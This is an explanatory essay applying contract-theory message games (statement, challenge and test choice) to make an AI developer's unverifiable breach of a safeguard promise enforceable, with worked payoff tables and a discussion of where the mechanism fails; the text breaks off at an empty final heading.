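# Message games that make a breach both AI developers can see enforceable in court

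## The problem: both developers know, but the court does not

A message game is a procedure, set out in a contract, in which the parties make recorded statements and choices, and these alone determine who pays what. Economists designed such games for agreements that depend on a fact both parties know but neither can prove. Promises between companies that develop advanced AI can easily depend on such a fact.

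Suppose Lab B promises a competing developer, Lab A, that it will complete certain safeguard work before deploying its next model. The work takes engineers away from the product and delays the launch, and Lab A has given something in return for the promise. Lab B then deploys. Both labs know whether Lab B finished the safeguards, because Lab A's staff worked closely with Lab B's. The dispute goes to a court, or to an arbitrator, who would face the same problem. The judge receives test reports that either a careful or a careless team could have written. A careful team would have tried hard to break the model and fixed what it found, but the judge has no way to tell whether Lab B's engineers did so.

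Contract theorists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. A fact is observable if both parties to the contract know it, and verifiable if someone can establish it before the court or arbitrator that enforces the contract. The fact that the contract should depend on is called the state. Here the two possible states are that Lab B kept its promise and that Lab B broke it. University of Oslo's *Lecture 6. Contracting with Unverifiable information* gives the example of a sports club that wants to repair its most run-down facility each winter. Every member can see whether the tennis court or the football pitch is in worse shape, but a member who sued the club would find it hard to prove this to a civil judge.

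Two related problems need different tools. If server logs or an inspection could show a court whether Lab B had breached the agreement, an ordinary penalty clause would be enough. If Lab A had no idea what Lab B had done, the problem would be detecting the breach, and a message game between the two would help little because it relies entirely on what the parties already know about each other.

### Why a plain penalty clause fails

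The obvious clause requires Lab B to pay a fixed sum if it did not do the safeguard work it promised. In a dispute, Lab A will allege a breach and Lab B will deny it, whatever the truth, because money is at stake and lying carries no penalty. The court therefore hears the same two statements whether or not Lab B did the work. If the court always believes Lab A, Lab B pays even when it did the work. If it always believes Lab B, Lab B never pays. If it splits the difference, Lab B pays half either way. Doing the work saves Lab B no money under any of these rules, so the clause gives it no reason to do the work.

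A designer might try punishing disagreement instead. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, consider a contract in which all parties announce the state. If they agree, the contract carries out what it prescribes for that state; if they disagree, everyone gets a bad outcome. For the two labs, this might mean that each writes "kept" or "broken" in a sealed envelope, and both forfeit a large deposit if their answers differ. After a breach, both writing "broken" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own answer. But both writing "kept" is also an equilibrium. And if Lab B did everything it promised, both writing "broken" is still an equilibrium, because Lab B would rather pay the penalty for a breach than lose the larger deposit. Each lab's answer depends on what it expects the other to write, which need not match what happened.

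Moore and Repullo doubt that people will settle on the truth as the natural meeting point, mainly because the parties may all prefer some lie. For example, if Lab B's penalty went to a public fund, Lab A would lose nothing by falsely writing "kept", and Lab B would gain a good deal.

### What a court can record

A court that cannot assess safeguard work can still read a signed statement, check its date, confirm a payment into escrow and note which of two written options a party picked. Moore and Repullo give the example of a club drawing up its constitution. The members cannot enforce a rule that ties the decision directly to what everyone wants, because outsiders never learn what everyone wants. But they can enforce a voting procedure, because a court can tell whether a member voted and can penalise one who did not. In a message game, the contract likewise attaches payments to moves that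 the court can record. The designer must arrange the moves so that parties who know the state will, out of self-interest, choose different moves in different states.

A contract with only two moves shows how this can work. In *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999), a sponsor hires a research unit to look for an innovation that neither can describe beforehand. Under the terms they lodge with a court, the unit describes a technique once the research is over. The sponsor then either accepts it and pays an agreed price, or refuses it and pays nothing. The contract forbids any other deal between them. Suppose a useful technique is worth 100 to the sponsor, a useless one is worth nothing, and the price is 70. If the research has succeeded, the unit can describe either kind, so the game can end in four ways.

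| Research unit describes | Sponsor's answer | Research unit receives | Sponsor's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a useful technique | accepts | 70 | 30 |
| a useful technique | refuses | 0 | 0 |
| a useless technique | accepts | 70 | −70 |
| a useless technique | refuses | 0 | 0 |

A game tree is a drawing of the same information. It starts at a point where the research unit chooses a description, with one branch for each. Each branch leads to a point where the sponsor accepts or refuses, and each of the four ends is labelled with its pair of payoffs. Backward induction means solving the tree from its ends. If the sponsor is offered a useful technique, it gains 30 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it accepts. If the technique is useless, it would lose 70 by accepting, so it refuses. The research unit can work this out in advance, so it describes the useful technique and collects 70.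 If the research has failed, the unit has only useless techniques to describe, and the sponsor refuses whichever it is offered.

The payment thus followed the success of the research, although the court saw only a description and a yes or no. This improves on the penalty clause because the sponsor must pay 70 if it says "yes", which makes sense only if the technique is useful, whereas merely calling it useful would be free.

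The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every player's choice is best at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Moore and Repullo take this definition from the economist Reinhard Selten. (A strategy specifies a choice for every point at which the player might have to move.) Suppose the sponsor says it will refuse everything, and the research unit, believing this, hands over a useless technique instead of describing the useful one. Neither can gain by changing its plan alone, because the sponsor does best to refuse a useless technique and the unit would get nothing either way. This is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and under it the contract fails. Subgame perfection excludes it because it depends on a threat that the sponsor would not carry out. If the unit did offer the useful technique, the sponsor would lose 30 by refusing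 it.

Moore and Repullo proposed using this requirement to eliminate the false agreements that spoil the sealed-envelope scheme. If the parties move in turn, a contract can give a would-be liar choices that remove the benefit of lying. Moore and Repullo give an example of a rule that a game of three moves in sequence can carry out, but that no game with a single round of moves can carry out as its only Nash equilibrium. However, the argument assumes more about the players than Nash equilibrium does. The research unit must be confident that the sponsor will take 30 over nothing, and the sponsor must be an organisation that would do so.

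Tirole's contract will not work for the two labs without changes. The sponsor's answer is informative because the sponsor gets the technique only by paying for it. Lab A has no comparable stake, because its answer doesn't affect whether Lab B's model has the safeguards. If Lab A could declare itself satisfied or dissatisfied, and were paid when dissatisfied, it would declare itself dissatisfied every time. The clause must also make Lab B reveal what it knows through a choice, which is why the standard mechanism has a third stage, in which the party accused of lying must pick between two options.

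### The dispute over incomplete contracts

Economists have argued about these games for more than three decades, largely because an influential theory of the firm seemed to require that they not work. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture (Hart 2017), describes how he and Sanford Grossman asked in the summer of 1983 why one firm would ever buy another when it could sign a contract with it. They answered that contracts are incomplete, and that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. For example, if a power plant is built next to a coal mine and the contract does not exclude coal with a high ash content, the mine's owner can demand a high price for anything better. Foreseeing this, the plant's owner may build elsewhere or buy the mine. The theory requires some things that matter, such as the effort each side puts into the relationship, to stay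 outside the contract even though both sides can see them.

Moore and Repullo's 1988 result put that premise in doubt. It showed that where the parties can transfer money or some other divisible private good, a game of at most three stages can implement almost any rule linking outcomes to the state, and that under quite reasonable circumstances two parties are enough. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) applied the technique to the incomplete-contract models and argued that in most of them it would not matter even if the parties could not describe the possible states in advance. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) acknowledged that the theory had been "under attack for its lack of rigorous foundations" and replied with a model in which contracts do stay incomplete. As Hart later summarised it, the model assumes that both parties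 are indifferent to risk, cannot bring in a third party, and are always free to renegotiate after the game is over. Hart said he was not very comfortable with these assumptions himself, and the finance professor Luigi Zingales credits him with "the intellectual courage to admit defeat" (quoted in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored*).

The theoretical argument therefore favored message games, but hardly anyone seems to have used them in practice. Hart wrote in 2017 that he knew of no real contract containing a mechanism of the Maskin and Tirole type. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), Maskin sets out a mechanism for teaching purposes and observes that auctions and options often follow a similar logic. He then asks in a footnote "why the market for institutions has not stepped into the breach" where those devices fall short, and calls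 the question important and unsolved.

Hart's answer is that people are not fully rational. He doubts the alternative explanation, that judges might not understand such clauses or might decline to enforce them, because there are many smart judges and, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he saw no movement towards accepting the idea. This is an argument by elimination, and it does not identify which part of rationality fails. It also passes quickly over the possibility that courts have seen no such clauses because lawyers, unsure how courts would receive them, have never drafted any. Still, commercial parties have not used these clauses, which are easy to write and would be valuable if they worked, so the clauses probably have some defect that the theorems assume away. Moore and Repullo themselves offered their most general constructions as a demonstration of what is possible,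 not of what is realistic.

### What a designer has to check

To include a message game, the agreement between Lab A and Lab B would have to specify who makes the statement, who may challenge it, which two options a challenged party faces, and how large the fines are. A game that works on paper may still fail to reveal the particular breach in question. The sponsor in Tirole's contract answered differently in different states because the technique's usefulness affected its payoff. If skipping the safeguards changes nothing that Lab B still cares about when the game begins, Lab B's choices will not reveal that it skipped them. Breaches that neither lab could have described when they signed pose another problem, and in a field as young as AI safety, these may be most breaches.

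The remaining difficulties come from the parties and their situation. They may renegotiate, replacing the outcome the contract prescribes with one they both prefer by then. Tirole's sponsor, for instance, could refuse a useful technique and then bargain for it. If the two split its value evenly, the sponsor would pay 50 instead of the 70 set by the contract. The people playing the game may retaliate against a challenge at their own expense, or doubt that the other side will reason as the theory expects. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how often people do either. Lab A may be nearly sure of a breach without being certain. And since the labs compete, Lab A may value a fine on Lab B because it hurts Lab B, apart from the money it brings in. Finally, the designer has to examine the promises AI developers have actually made and identify those a rival could see being broken.

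## Writing the clause: statement, challenge and test

The standard mechanism of Moore and Repullo has three stages. First, one party states the fact. Second, the other party accepts the statement or makes a challenge, a formal claim that the statement is false. Third, if there is a challenge, the first party must pick one of two options, called the test choice, which the drafters design so that a liar and a truthful party pick differently. If the second party can predict this pick, it will challenge false statements and accept true ones. If the first party expects this, it will tell the truth.

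### Where the result holds

Moore and Repullo prove their result for "economic environments," in which the parties can transfer money or a similar good. In addition, for any two states, some party must rank a pair of outcomes one way in one state and the opposite way in the other. Economists call this a preference reversal, and the pair of outcomes is a test choice. With three or more parties and a few technical conditions, a game can then implement any rule that assigns an outcome to each state, meaning that in every state the game's subgame-perfect equilibria lead only to the outcome the rule prescribes.

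A message game is harder to design for two parties than for three. When one of three parties contradicts the other two, the game can treat that party as the accuser, but when two parties contradict each other, nothing shows who is accusing whom. Moore and Repullo's general game for two parties therefore needs a "bad outcome", which both parties like less than anything the rule might prescribe and which they get if they disagree at the start. A contract can easily create one by making both parties give away some money.

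If an outcome is right in one state but should not be an equilibrium in another, some party must gain by departing from it in the second state. Either that party's own ranking of outcomes has reversed between the states, or its departure leads to a later point in the game where someone's best move has changed. That change has the same two possible explanations, so the sequence continues until it reaches a party whose ranking has reversed. Moore and Repullo show that in economic environments the designer can always find a sequence that reaches a reversal within three stages, which is why the game needs no more than three.

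The result is weaker when the parties cannot pay each other. *Subgame Perfect Implementation: A Full Characterization* (Vartiainen, 2007) works out exactly which rules such games can implement among three or more parties. It gives an example with three voters and five alternatives in which no such game can implement the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. According to *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), the exact condition for two parties is still unknown, but this matters little for two AI developers because they can pay each other.

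### What moving in turn adds

Maskin had already shown that a game with a single round of moves can have the prescribed outcome as its only Nash equilibrium outcome only if the rule meets a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. If a monotonic rule prescribes an outcome in one state, it must prescribe the same outcome in any other state where that outcome has not fallen in any party's ranking, meaning that no party has come to prefer an alternative to it that the party did not prefer before.

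In the original state, some combination of moves produces the outcome, and nobody gains by changing only their own move. In the other state, everything they could switch to is still no better for them. The same moves are therefore an equilibrium in both states, so the game can produce the same outcome in both.

Monotonicity prevents a rule from charging people according to what they gain. In Moore and Repullo's example, each household values a bridge at 1, and the bridge costs less than the households' combined valuations. If one household's valuation rises to 100, the bridge has become no less attractive to anyone, so a monotonic rule cannot make that household pay more.

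A penalty for skipping safeguards fails the condition too. Suppose the contract can order cash payments, and can make Lab B promise compensation to outsiders if its model causes a serious incident. The rule is that Lab B pays nothing if it did the safeguard work and 15 if it skipped it. Skipping the work makes an incident more likely, so a promise of compensation costs Lab B more after a breach. Lab B therefore still prefers paying nothing to every outcome it liked less when it had done the work. Lab A cares only about its own cash, so its ranking stays the same. Monotonicity would then require Lab B to pay nothing after a breach as well, but the rule requires 15. So no game with a single round of moves can have the rule's payments as its only equilibrium outcomes.

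A game in which the parties take turns can still work, because subgame perfection removes the unwanted equilibria.

### A buyer, a seller and two fines

Maskin sets out the mechanism for a buyer and a seller who plan to trade one unit of a good that does not exist yet. The seller spends money on research, which raises the good's value to the buyer, v. The buyer invests in an input that lowers the seller's production cost, c. By the time they trade, both know v and c, but the court knows neither.

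The contract sets the price at v + c + k, where k is a constant they agree on at signing. After paying its production cost, the seller is left with v + k, so it keeps the whole benefit of its research. The buyer is left with −c − k, so it keeps the whole benefit of any reduction in cost. Each therefore invests the efficient amount, provided the price uses the true v and c. But the buyer would like to understate v to lower the price, and the seller would like to overstate c to raise it.

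The mechanism elicits the true figures as follows:

1. The buyer states a value, s, and the seller states a cost.
2. The seller may challenge the buyer's figure. If it does, the buyer pays the seller a fine, f. The buyer then chooses between two trades: quantity q₁ at price p₁, or quantity q₂ at price p₂. Each quantity is either zero or one.
3. If the buyer picks q₂, the challenge succeeds, that trade goes ahead and the game ends. If the buyer picks q₁, the challenge fails. That trade goes ahead, and the seller pays a fine of 2f.
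4. If the seller makes no challenge, the buyer may challenge the seller's cost figure under the same rules. If neither challenges, they trade at the price that their two statements imply.

The seller proposes the two trades, but a buyer whose stated value is true must prefer the first:

q₁s − p₁ > q₂s − p₂

If the buyer has lied, so that s differs from v, the seller can find a pair that also satisfies

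q₁v − p₁ < q₂v − p₂

Suppose the good is worth 100 to the buyer, but the buyer says it is worth 40. The seller can offer a choice between no trade at a price of zero and one unit at a price of 70. A buyer who valued the good at 40 would choose no trade, since it would lose 30 by buying. This buyer values it at 100 and gains 30 by buying, so it buys and the challenge succeeds. If the buyer had told the truth, s and v would be equal and the two inequalities would contradict each other, so no pair of trades could make the challenge succeed. A seller who challenged a true statement would collect f, pay 2f and end up worse off by f, so it has no reason to do so.

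The buyer has already paid the fine f when it chooses between the two trades, and it gets nothing back whichever it picks. The fine therefore doesn't affect the choice, and the designer can make it as large as deterrence requires without disturbing the test. In Moore and Repullo's version, too, the same fine appears in both of the options that a challenged party faces. They need to assume that there is a limit to what anyone can gain by lying, so that some fine exceeds it.

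The seller's fine of 2f has to go to an outsider. If it went to the buyer, a buyer who had lied would pick q₁ to collect it, and valid challenges would fail. But paying an outsider gives both parties a reason to make a deal before the fine is paid, a weakness that a later section discusses. With three or more parties, the fine can go to another member of the group. Moore and Repullo also show that in a larger group, each party's private fact needs to be known to only one other party. If five developers made safety promises to each other, each would need one other developer able to see whether it kept its promise.

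In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) solve a small example from Hart and Moore that shows how narrow the margins can be. A good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, who is supposed to pay its true value. If the buyer says 10 and the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer does so, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

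When the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer gets 8 from buying and 7 from refusing, so it buys. The seller makes 15 by challenging, compared with 10 if it had kept quiet. After the fine, the buyer ends up with −1 for lying, when it would have had zero by being honest. When the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer would get 4 from buying and 5 from refusing, so it would refuse. That would leave the seller with −4, so the seller doesn't challenge.

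The buyer accepts the offer whenever the good is worth more than 12 to it, so its response shows whether the value is above 12. The test works because 12 lies between the two values that the parties think possible.

### The clause for the two labs

The labs need to establish only whether Lab B kept its promise, so one statement and one possible challenge are enough. The figures here, in millions of dollars, are invented for illustration.

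The safeguard work costs Lab B 8, including the cost of a later launch. After deployment, Lab B files a signed statement with the arbitrator saying "kept" or "broken". If it says "broken", it pays Lab A 15 and the matter is closed. If it says "kept", Lab A has a fixed period to challenge the statement. If Lab A doesn't challenge it, nobody pays.

If Lab A challenges, Lab B pays a fine of 30 into escrow and must either pay 10 in cash or sign an indemnity, a binding promise to pay 200 if its model causes a serious incident within a set period. Both the cash and any payment under the indemnity go to an outsider, such as a fund for people harmed by AI systems. The risk of an incident is 1% if Lab B did the work it promised and 10% if it did not, so the indemnity costs Lab B an average of 2 in the first case and 20 in the second.

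Under the contract, paying the cash proves the challenge right, and Lab A receives the 30 in escrow. Signing the indemnity proves the challenge wrong, so the 30 in escrow goes to the outsider and Lab A pays the outsider another 30. The net payments match Maskin's, where the seller collects f and then pays 2f. In both cases, a challenger whose challenge fails loses one fine overall, and the outsider receives two.

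The game can end in four ways. The table leaves out the 8 that Lab B spends if it does the work.

| How the game ends | Lab B, if it kept the promise | Lab B, if it broke the promise | Lab A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B states "broken" | −15 | −15 | +15 |
| Lab B states "kept", no challenge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenge, Lab B pays cash | −40 | −40 | +30 |
| Challenge, Lab B signs the indemnity | −32 | −50 | −30 |

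Suppose Lab B did the work. If Lab A challenged, Lab B would sign the indemnity, because an expected cost of 2 is better than paying 10. Lab A would then lose 30, but it loses nothing by keeping quiet, so it does not challenge. Lab B can therefore state "kept" and pay nothing, whereas stating "broken" would cost it 15.

Now suppose Lab B skipped the work. If it stated "kept" and Lab A challenged, Lab B would pay the 10 in cash, because the indemnity would cost it 20 on average. Lab A would gain 30, so it would certainly challenge. Lying would cost Lab B 40 in all and admitting the breach would cost 15, so Lab B states "broken" and pays.

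Lab B can predict all this before it decides whether to do the work. Keeping the promise costs it 8. Breaking it costs 15 if Lab B then admits the breach and 40 if it lies, so Lab B keeps the promise and says so. The arbitrator receives one signed statement, Lab A lets the deadline pass, and no money changes hands, so a clause that works perfectly would appear to an outsider to have no effect.

The game also has a Nash equilibrium that rests on a bluff, like the sponsor's threat in Tirole's contract to refuse everything. Lab B skips the work, states "kept" and threatens to sign the indemnity if challenged, and Lab A believes the threat and doesn't challenge. Subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out, because Lab B would lose 10 by signing the indemnity instead of paying the cash. If Lab A doesn't believe the threat, it challenges and collects 30.

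### What each number must satisfy

Most of the figures could be quite different without changing the result. The ranges below hold the other figures fixed.

| Term of the clause | Value | Range that works |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for an admitted breach | 15 | above 8 and below 40 |
| Lab B's fine after a challenge | 30 | above 5 |
| Cash option | 10 | above 2 and below 20 |
| Indemnity | 200 | above 100 and below 1,000 |
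| Lab A's reward if the challenge succeeds | 30 | above 0 |
| Lab A's fine if the challenge fails | 30 | above 0 |

The payment for an admitted breach makes Lab B do the work, so it must exceed the 8 that Lab B would save by skipping the work. It must also be smaller than the cost of lying and facing a challenge, which is the fine plus the 10 in cash. Otherwise a lab that had broken its promise would have no reason to admit it. This second requirement sets the lower limit on Lab B's fine. With a fine of 4, lying would cost 14 and admitting the breach would cost 15.

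The cash option must be more than the indemnity's expected cost to a lab that did the work, and less than its expected cost to a lab that did not. With a cash option of 10 and an indemnity of 200, the arbitrator is in effect asking Lab B whether it thinks the risk of an incident is below 5%, the point at which the two options cost the same. The drafters should set this cut-off well away from both of the risks they expect. A cash option of 3 would lower it to 1.5%, so a lab that had done the work but put its risk at 2% would pay the cash and appear to admit a breach it had not committed.

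Lab A's reward has to exceed the cost of a challenge, including legal fees and staff time. Lab A needs the reward because challenging cannot undo a breach that has already happened. The fine for a failed challenge deters Lab A from challenging when Lab B has kept the agreement. Without it, Lab A could challenge every statement of "kept" for the chance of a reward. A competitor that profits from Lab B's losses may need a larger fine to deter it, as the section on rivalry discusses.

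Who receives the fines matters as much as their size. If Lab B got its own fine of 30 back after a failed challenge, a Lab B that had broken its promise would choose between paying 10 in cash and signing the indemnity, which would cost it 20 on average but return 30. It would sign, and Lab A would lose a valid challenge. The same would happen if Lab B received Lab A's fine. Any refund above 10 would spoil the test, because a guilty Lab B saves only 10 by paying cash instead of signing.

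If Lab A challenges an innocent Lab B by mistake, Lab B proves the challenge wrong and still loses 32, four times the cost of the work it promised and did. In the theory, this loss is harmless because nobody challenges a true statement in equilibrium, so the formal conditions set no upper limit on the fines. Real drafters would want a limit, since people make mistakes and a board might refuse to sign a clause under which an honest company could lose so much.

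### What the solution takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the outsider and the labs will receive what the contract awards them. Escrow secures the fines if both labs deposit the money before the model is deployed. The indemnity is harder to secure, because the payment may fall due years later, after an incident that has ruined Lab B. A lab that expects to be able to pay at most 80 treats an indemnity of 200 as one of 80. If it has breached, the indemnity costs it only 8 on average, which is less than the cash, so it signs and passes the test. The clause therefore needs a guarantee from an insurer or a bank for comfortably more than 100. It also needs a definition of a serious incident that a court can apply, because whether one occurred is the one fact about the world that the court may have to establish.

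Each lab must also care only about its own expected money. If Lab B dislikes risk, the indemnity will seem more expensive to it than its average cost, whether or not it did the work. The test still works as long as an honest lab would rather sign than pay 10. Anger is a greater threat, because a guilty Lab B that signs the indemnity out of spite gives up 10 and turns Lab A's gain of 30 into a loss of 30. If Lab A fears this, it might not challenge at all.

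Lab B's expectations about Lab A matter just as much. Lab B keeps its promise because it expects Lab A to challenge a lie. If it thought the chance of a challenge was below 20%, it would expect to lose less than 8 on average by breaking the promise and lying, and it would skip the work. The clause still works if Lab B has considerable doubt that Lab A would challenge a lie, but it fails if Lab B thinks Lab A is too timid or too confused to do so.

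The solution also assumes that the labs cannot make side deals. They would have a reason to make one, because after a failed challenge they lose a combined 60, which both would prefer to divide between themselves.

The state must also be common knowledge, meaning that both labs know whether Lab B did the work, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Every step of the argument relies on this. Lab A challenges because it is sure what Lab B will pick, and Lab B tells the truth because it is sure that Lab A is sure. Aghion and colleagues proved that when a rule is not Maskin monotonic, even tiny departures from common knowledge can give any such game an equilibrium with the wrong outcome. A survey, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), treats this as the main negative result of its period on multi-stage games. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation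 to Work*, have since designed two-stage games that tolerate small amounts of doubt.

Finally, the labs must roughly agree on the risks of 1% and 10%, and Lab B must believe them. Lab B's choice in the test shows what it expects an indemnity to cost, and the drafters infer from this whether it did the work. A lab that skipped the safeguards but sincerely believed its risk was 3% would sign the indemnity, and Lab A would pay 30 even though its challenge was correct. If skipping the work made no difference to the risk, no figures could make the test effective.

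## Finding which breaches the test can bring out

The indemnity works because skipping the safeguards leaves Lab B with a riskier model. Some breaches have no such lasting effect. Suppose Lab B also promised to test whether an older model could help someone make a biological weapon. It never ran the test and has since retired the model, so nobody can use it. Both labs know this. If Lab A challenges, Lab B again chooses between paying $10 million in cash and signing the $200 million indemnity.

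| Model | What Lab B did | Average cost of the indemnity | Cash option | Lab B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in use | Added the safeguards | 2 | 10 | Signs |
| Still in use | Skipped the safeguards | 20 | 10 | Pays cash |
| Retired | Ran the test | 0 | 10 | Signs |
| Retired | Skipped the test | 0 | 10 | Signs |

A retired model cannot cause an incident, so the indemnity costs Lab B nothing whether or not it ran the test. Lab B signs either way, and Lab A would lose 30 by making a correct challenge. Lab A therefore doesn't challenge, and Lab B can state "kept" without risk. Larger fines would not help, because Lab B pays the same fine whichever option it picks.

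The same problem can arise before a model retires. Suppose the risk of an incident is spread evenly over the period the indemnity covers, and Lab B will withdraw its model a quarter of the way through. The risks fall from 1% and 10% to 0.25% and 2.5%, so the indemnity's expected cost is 0.5 for an innocent lab and 5 for a guilty one, and even a guilty lab would rather sign than pay 10. Raising the indemnity to 800 would bring the expected costs back to 2 and 20, but a bank or insurer would have to guarantee the larger sum, and no sum is large enough once the model is out of use. The drafters should therefore set the deadline for challenges soon after deployment.

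### Why the parties must still care

A fact is payoff-relevant if it changes how some party ranks the outcomes still available when the parties play the message game. Tirole gives the example of an employee who served a firm well in ways that nobody can measure and that no longer affect what either side stands to gain. The value of those services is "sunk", and no game can reliably make the two sides reveal it.

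Suppose that Lab A and Lab B would each rank every outcome, and every gamble between outcomes, the same way whether or not Lab B had broken its promise. The contract has to offer them the same moves in both cases, because the court doesn't know whether Lab B broke it. Any plan that is best for either lab in one case is then also best for that lab in the other, so the two cases have the same equilibria, however many stages and fines the drafters add. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, note that this holds under virtually any theory of how people play games, if players care only about outcomes.

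The labs might still tell the truth, but, as in the sealed-envelope scheme, the contract would not make them more likely to agree on the truth than on a lie.

This is why the test choice needs a preference reversal. If the risk of an incident is p after a kept promise and q after a broken one, the indemnity is L and the cash option is c, Lab B's preference reverses in the right direction only if

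p × L < c < q × L

If p and q are equal, no c satisfies both inequalities. If they are close, some c does, but a small error in an honest lab's estimate could make the lab appear guilty. For example, if the safeguards only reduce the risk from 1.2% to 1%, the cut-off must lie between those figures. A larger indemnity would raise the sums at stake without making the estimates more accurate. The clause is therefore suited to safeguards that change the risk by a larger factor than the likely error in the labs' estimates.

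The ranking that reverses could also be Lab A's. Tirole points out that charging extra for the decision a party prefers can reveal how strongly the party prefers it. Suppose Lab A shares unpublished safety research with Lab B. Another year of sharing is worth 12 to Lab A if Lab B keeps its promises, and -12 if it does not. The drafters could then have Lab A make the statement and take the test. If Lab A falsely stated "broken" to collect the 15, Lab B would challenge. Lab A would then pay a fine and choose between sharing for another year and stopping at once. It would keep sharing, whereas a lab that believed its own accusation would stop.

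This version could work even for a retired model, since Lab A's choice depends on how much it trusts Lab B as a partner. It fails if Lab A would want to continue the partnership even knowing that Lab B had broken one promise, which seems quite likely if the partnership is valuable for other reasons.

### Equivalent states

Maskin and Tirole define precisely when two states are too similar for a message game to separate. Their definition uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers assigned to outcomes so that a party facing a choice between gambles picks the one with the highest average. Two states are equivalent if, for each party i,

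uᵢ(x, yᵢ) = αᵢ × u′ᵢ(π(x), yᵢ) + βᵢ

for every action x and every payment yᵢ. Here uᵢ is the party's utility in one state and u′ᵢ its utility in the other. The function π pairs each action available in the first state with one available in the second. The number αᵢ is positive, and βᵢ can be any number.

Multiplying all of a party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes none of its choices. Lab B breached only because skipping the work saved it 8. But if Lab B cares only about its expected money, the saving adds 8 to every outcome it can still reach, so it has no effect on what Lab B chooses in the test.

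Maskin and Tirole need the function π because their contracts cover actions that nobody can describe beforehand, so the contracts cannot treat an action in one state differently from its counterpart in the other. The labs' contract names its options, cash and an indemnity, so two states are indistinguishable only if each party ranks those options the same way in both.

A contract is welfare-neutral if it gives the parties the same utilities in any two equivalent states, after adjusting by α and β. Because a message game has the same equilibria in equivalent states, it can enforce only welfare-neutral contracts. A clause that makes Lab B pay 15 for skipping the test on the retired model, and nothing for running it, is not welfare-neutral.

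### Three contracts that fail

Maskin and Tirole illustrate the limit with two parties. The second party works or shirks, and then the two carry out one of two actions. Each cell gives the first party's payoff and then the second's, with 1 already subtracted from the second's if that party works.

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Second party worked | 3, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Second party shirked | 0, 2 | 2, 5 |

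The ideal contract prescribes the second action after work and the first action after shirking. The second party would then get 4 by working and 2 by shirking, so it would work, and the payoffs would be 5 and 4.

But by the time the parties choose an action, both prefer the second one, whether or not the second party worked. The first party gains 2 from it and the second party gains 3. Shirking has already cost the first party 3 and saved the second party 1, and no later choice changes that. If nobody could describe the actions in advance, a message game that leads to the second action after work must also lead to it after shirking. The second party then gets 5 by shirking and 4 by working. If the game instead led to the first action with probability λ in both cases, the second party would get 5 − 3λ by shirking and 4 − 3λ by working, so it would shirk whatever λ is.

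In another of their examples, a producer makes a widget whose quality may be high or low. Working makes high quality more likely and also makes the widget blue, whereas shirking makes it red. Nobody cares about the colour, but it shows whether the producer worked. If the parties can foresee this and a court can see the colour, the contract can pay the producer only for a blue widget. A producer who dislikes risk then works and bears no risk.

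If the parties cannot foresee the colours, they lose this protection. They can still make the payment depend on quality, because the buyer cares about quality, but then a producer who worked hard and was unlucky receives less. If a court cannot verify quality either, the parties must sometimes give up trading a low-quality widget to preserve the producer's incentive to work hard. An AI developer's test logs may resemble the widget's colour. They can be excellent evidence of effort, but the labs will have no reason to reveal what the logs contain if it doesn't affect any decision they still have to make.

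The third case is the standard model of a principal who hires an agent. Nobody can observe the agent's effort, and the principal later makes a larger or smaller profit. The only decision left is how much to pay the agent. If the principal is risk-neutral, its profit doesn't affect its preferences between sums of money, so all levels of profit are equivalent. The best contract nevertheless pays the agent according to the profit. Maskin and Tirole conclude that the parties must describe such a measure of performance in advance, and Tirole adds that a court must be able to verify it.

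### Why economists worried less about this limit

To challenge the incomplete-contract models, Maskin and Tirole had to show that this limit did not apply to most of them. Their Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the parties lose nothing by using only welfare-neutral contracts.

The first condition is that the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities of money is the same in equivalent states. The parties then gain nothing by insuring each other against one of these states, so they do not need a contract that distinguishes between the states for that purpose. The condition holds, for example, if both parties are indifferent to risk.

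Maskin and Tirole also give an example in which it fails. Two risk-averse parties face opposite shocks, so that one loses what the other gains, and they do not know in advance who will lose. After the shocks, they can take an action that doubles them or one that cancels them. Both parties would like to sign a contract that always cancels the shocks, but whoever turns out to be lucky will prefer to double them. If the parties cannot describe the actions when they sign, the contract can distinguish the actions only by who prefers which. The first party prefers the cancelling action in one state and the second party prefers it in the other, so the contract cannot always select it.

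The second condition, "unidentified effort", is that if someone knows that one of two equivalent states has occurred, learning which one tells them nothing more about how hard anyone worked. The proof replaces any contract with one that uses a lottery. Suppose a contract pays a producer 20 for a blue widget and nothing for a red one. If half the widgets come out blue however hard the producer works, the parties can toss a coin to decide whether the producer gets 20 or nothing for each widget, whatever its colour. Both contracts pay an average of 10 per widget. But if working makes 90% of the widgets blue and shirking makes 10% blue, the original contract pays an average of 18 for working and 2 for shirking, and no lottery that ignores colour can reproduce that difference.

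Maskin and Tirole found that virtually all the incomplete-contract models they knew of met both conditions, and Maskin said much the same in 2002. Most are models of trade, like his example of the buyer and the seller. In these models, the investments affect value and cost, which still matter to the parties when they trade.

Theorem 2 is therefore a good reply to the economists, but it doesn't help with the skipped test. For the labs, the state is whether Lab B did the work. If the two states are equivalent, learning which one occurred reveals everything about Lab B's effort, so the second condition fails. The drafters must make sure from the start that the states are not equivalent.

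### Attaching a cost before the work is due

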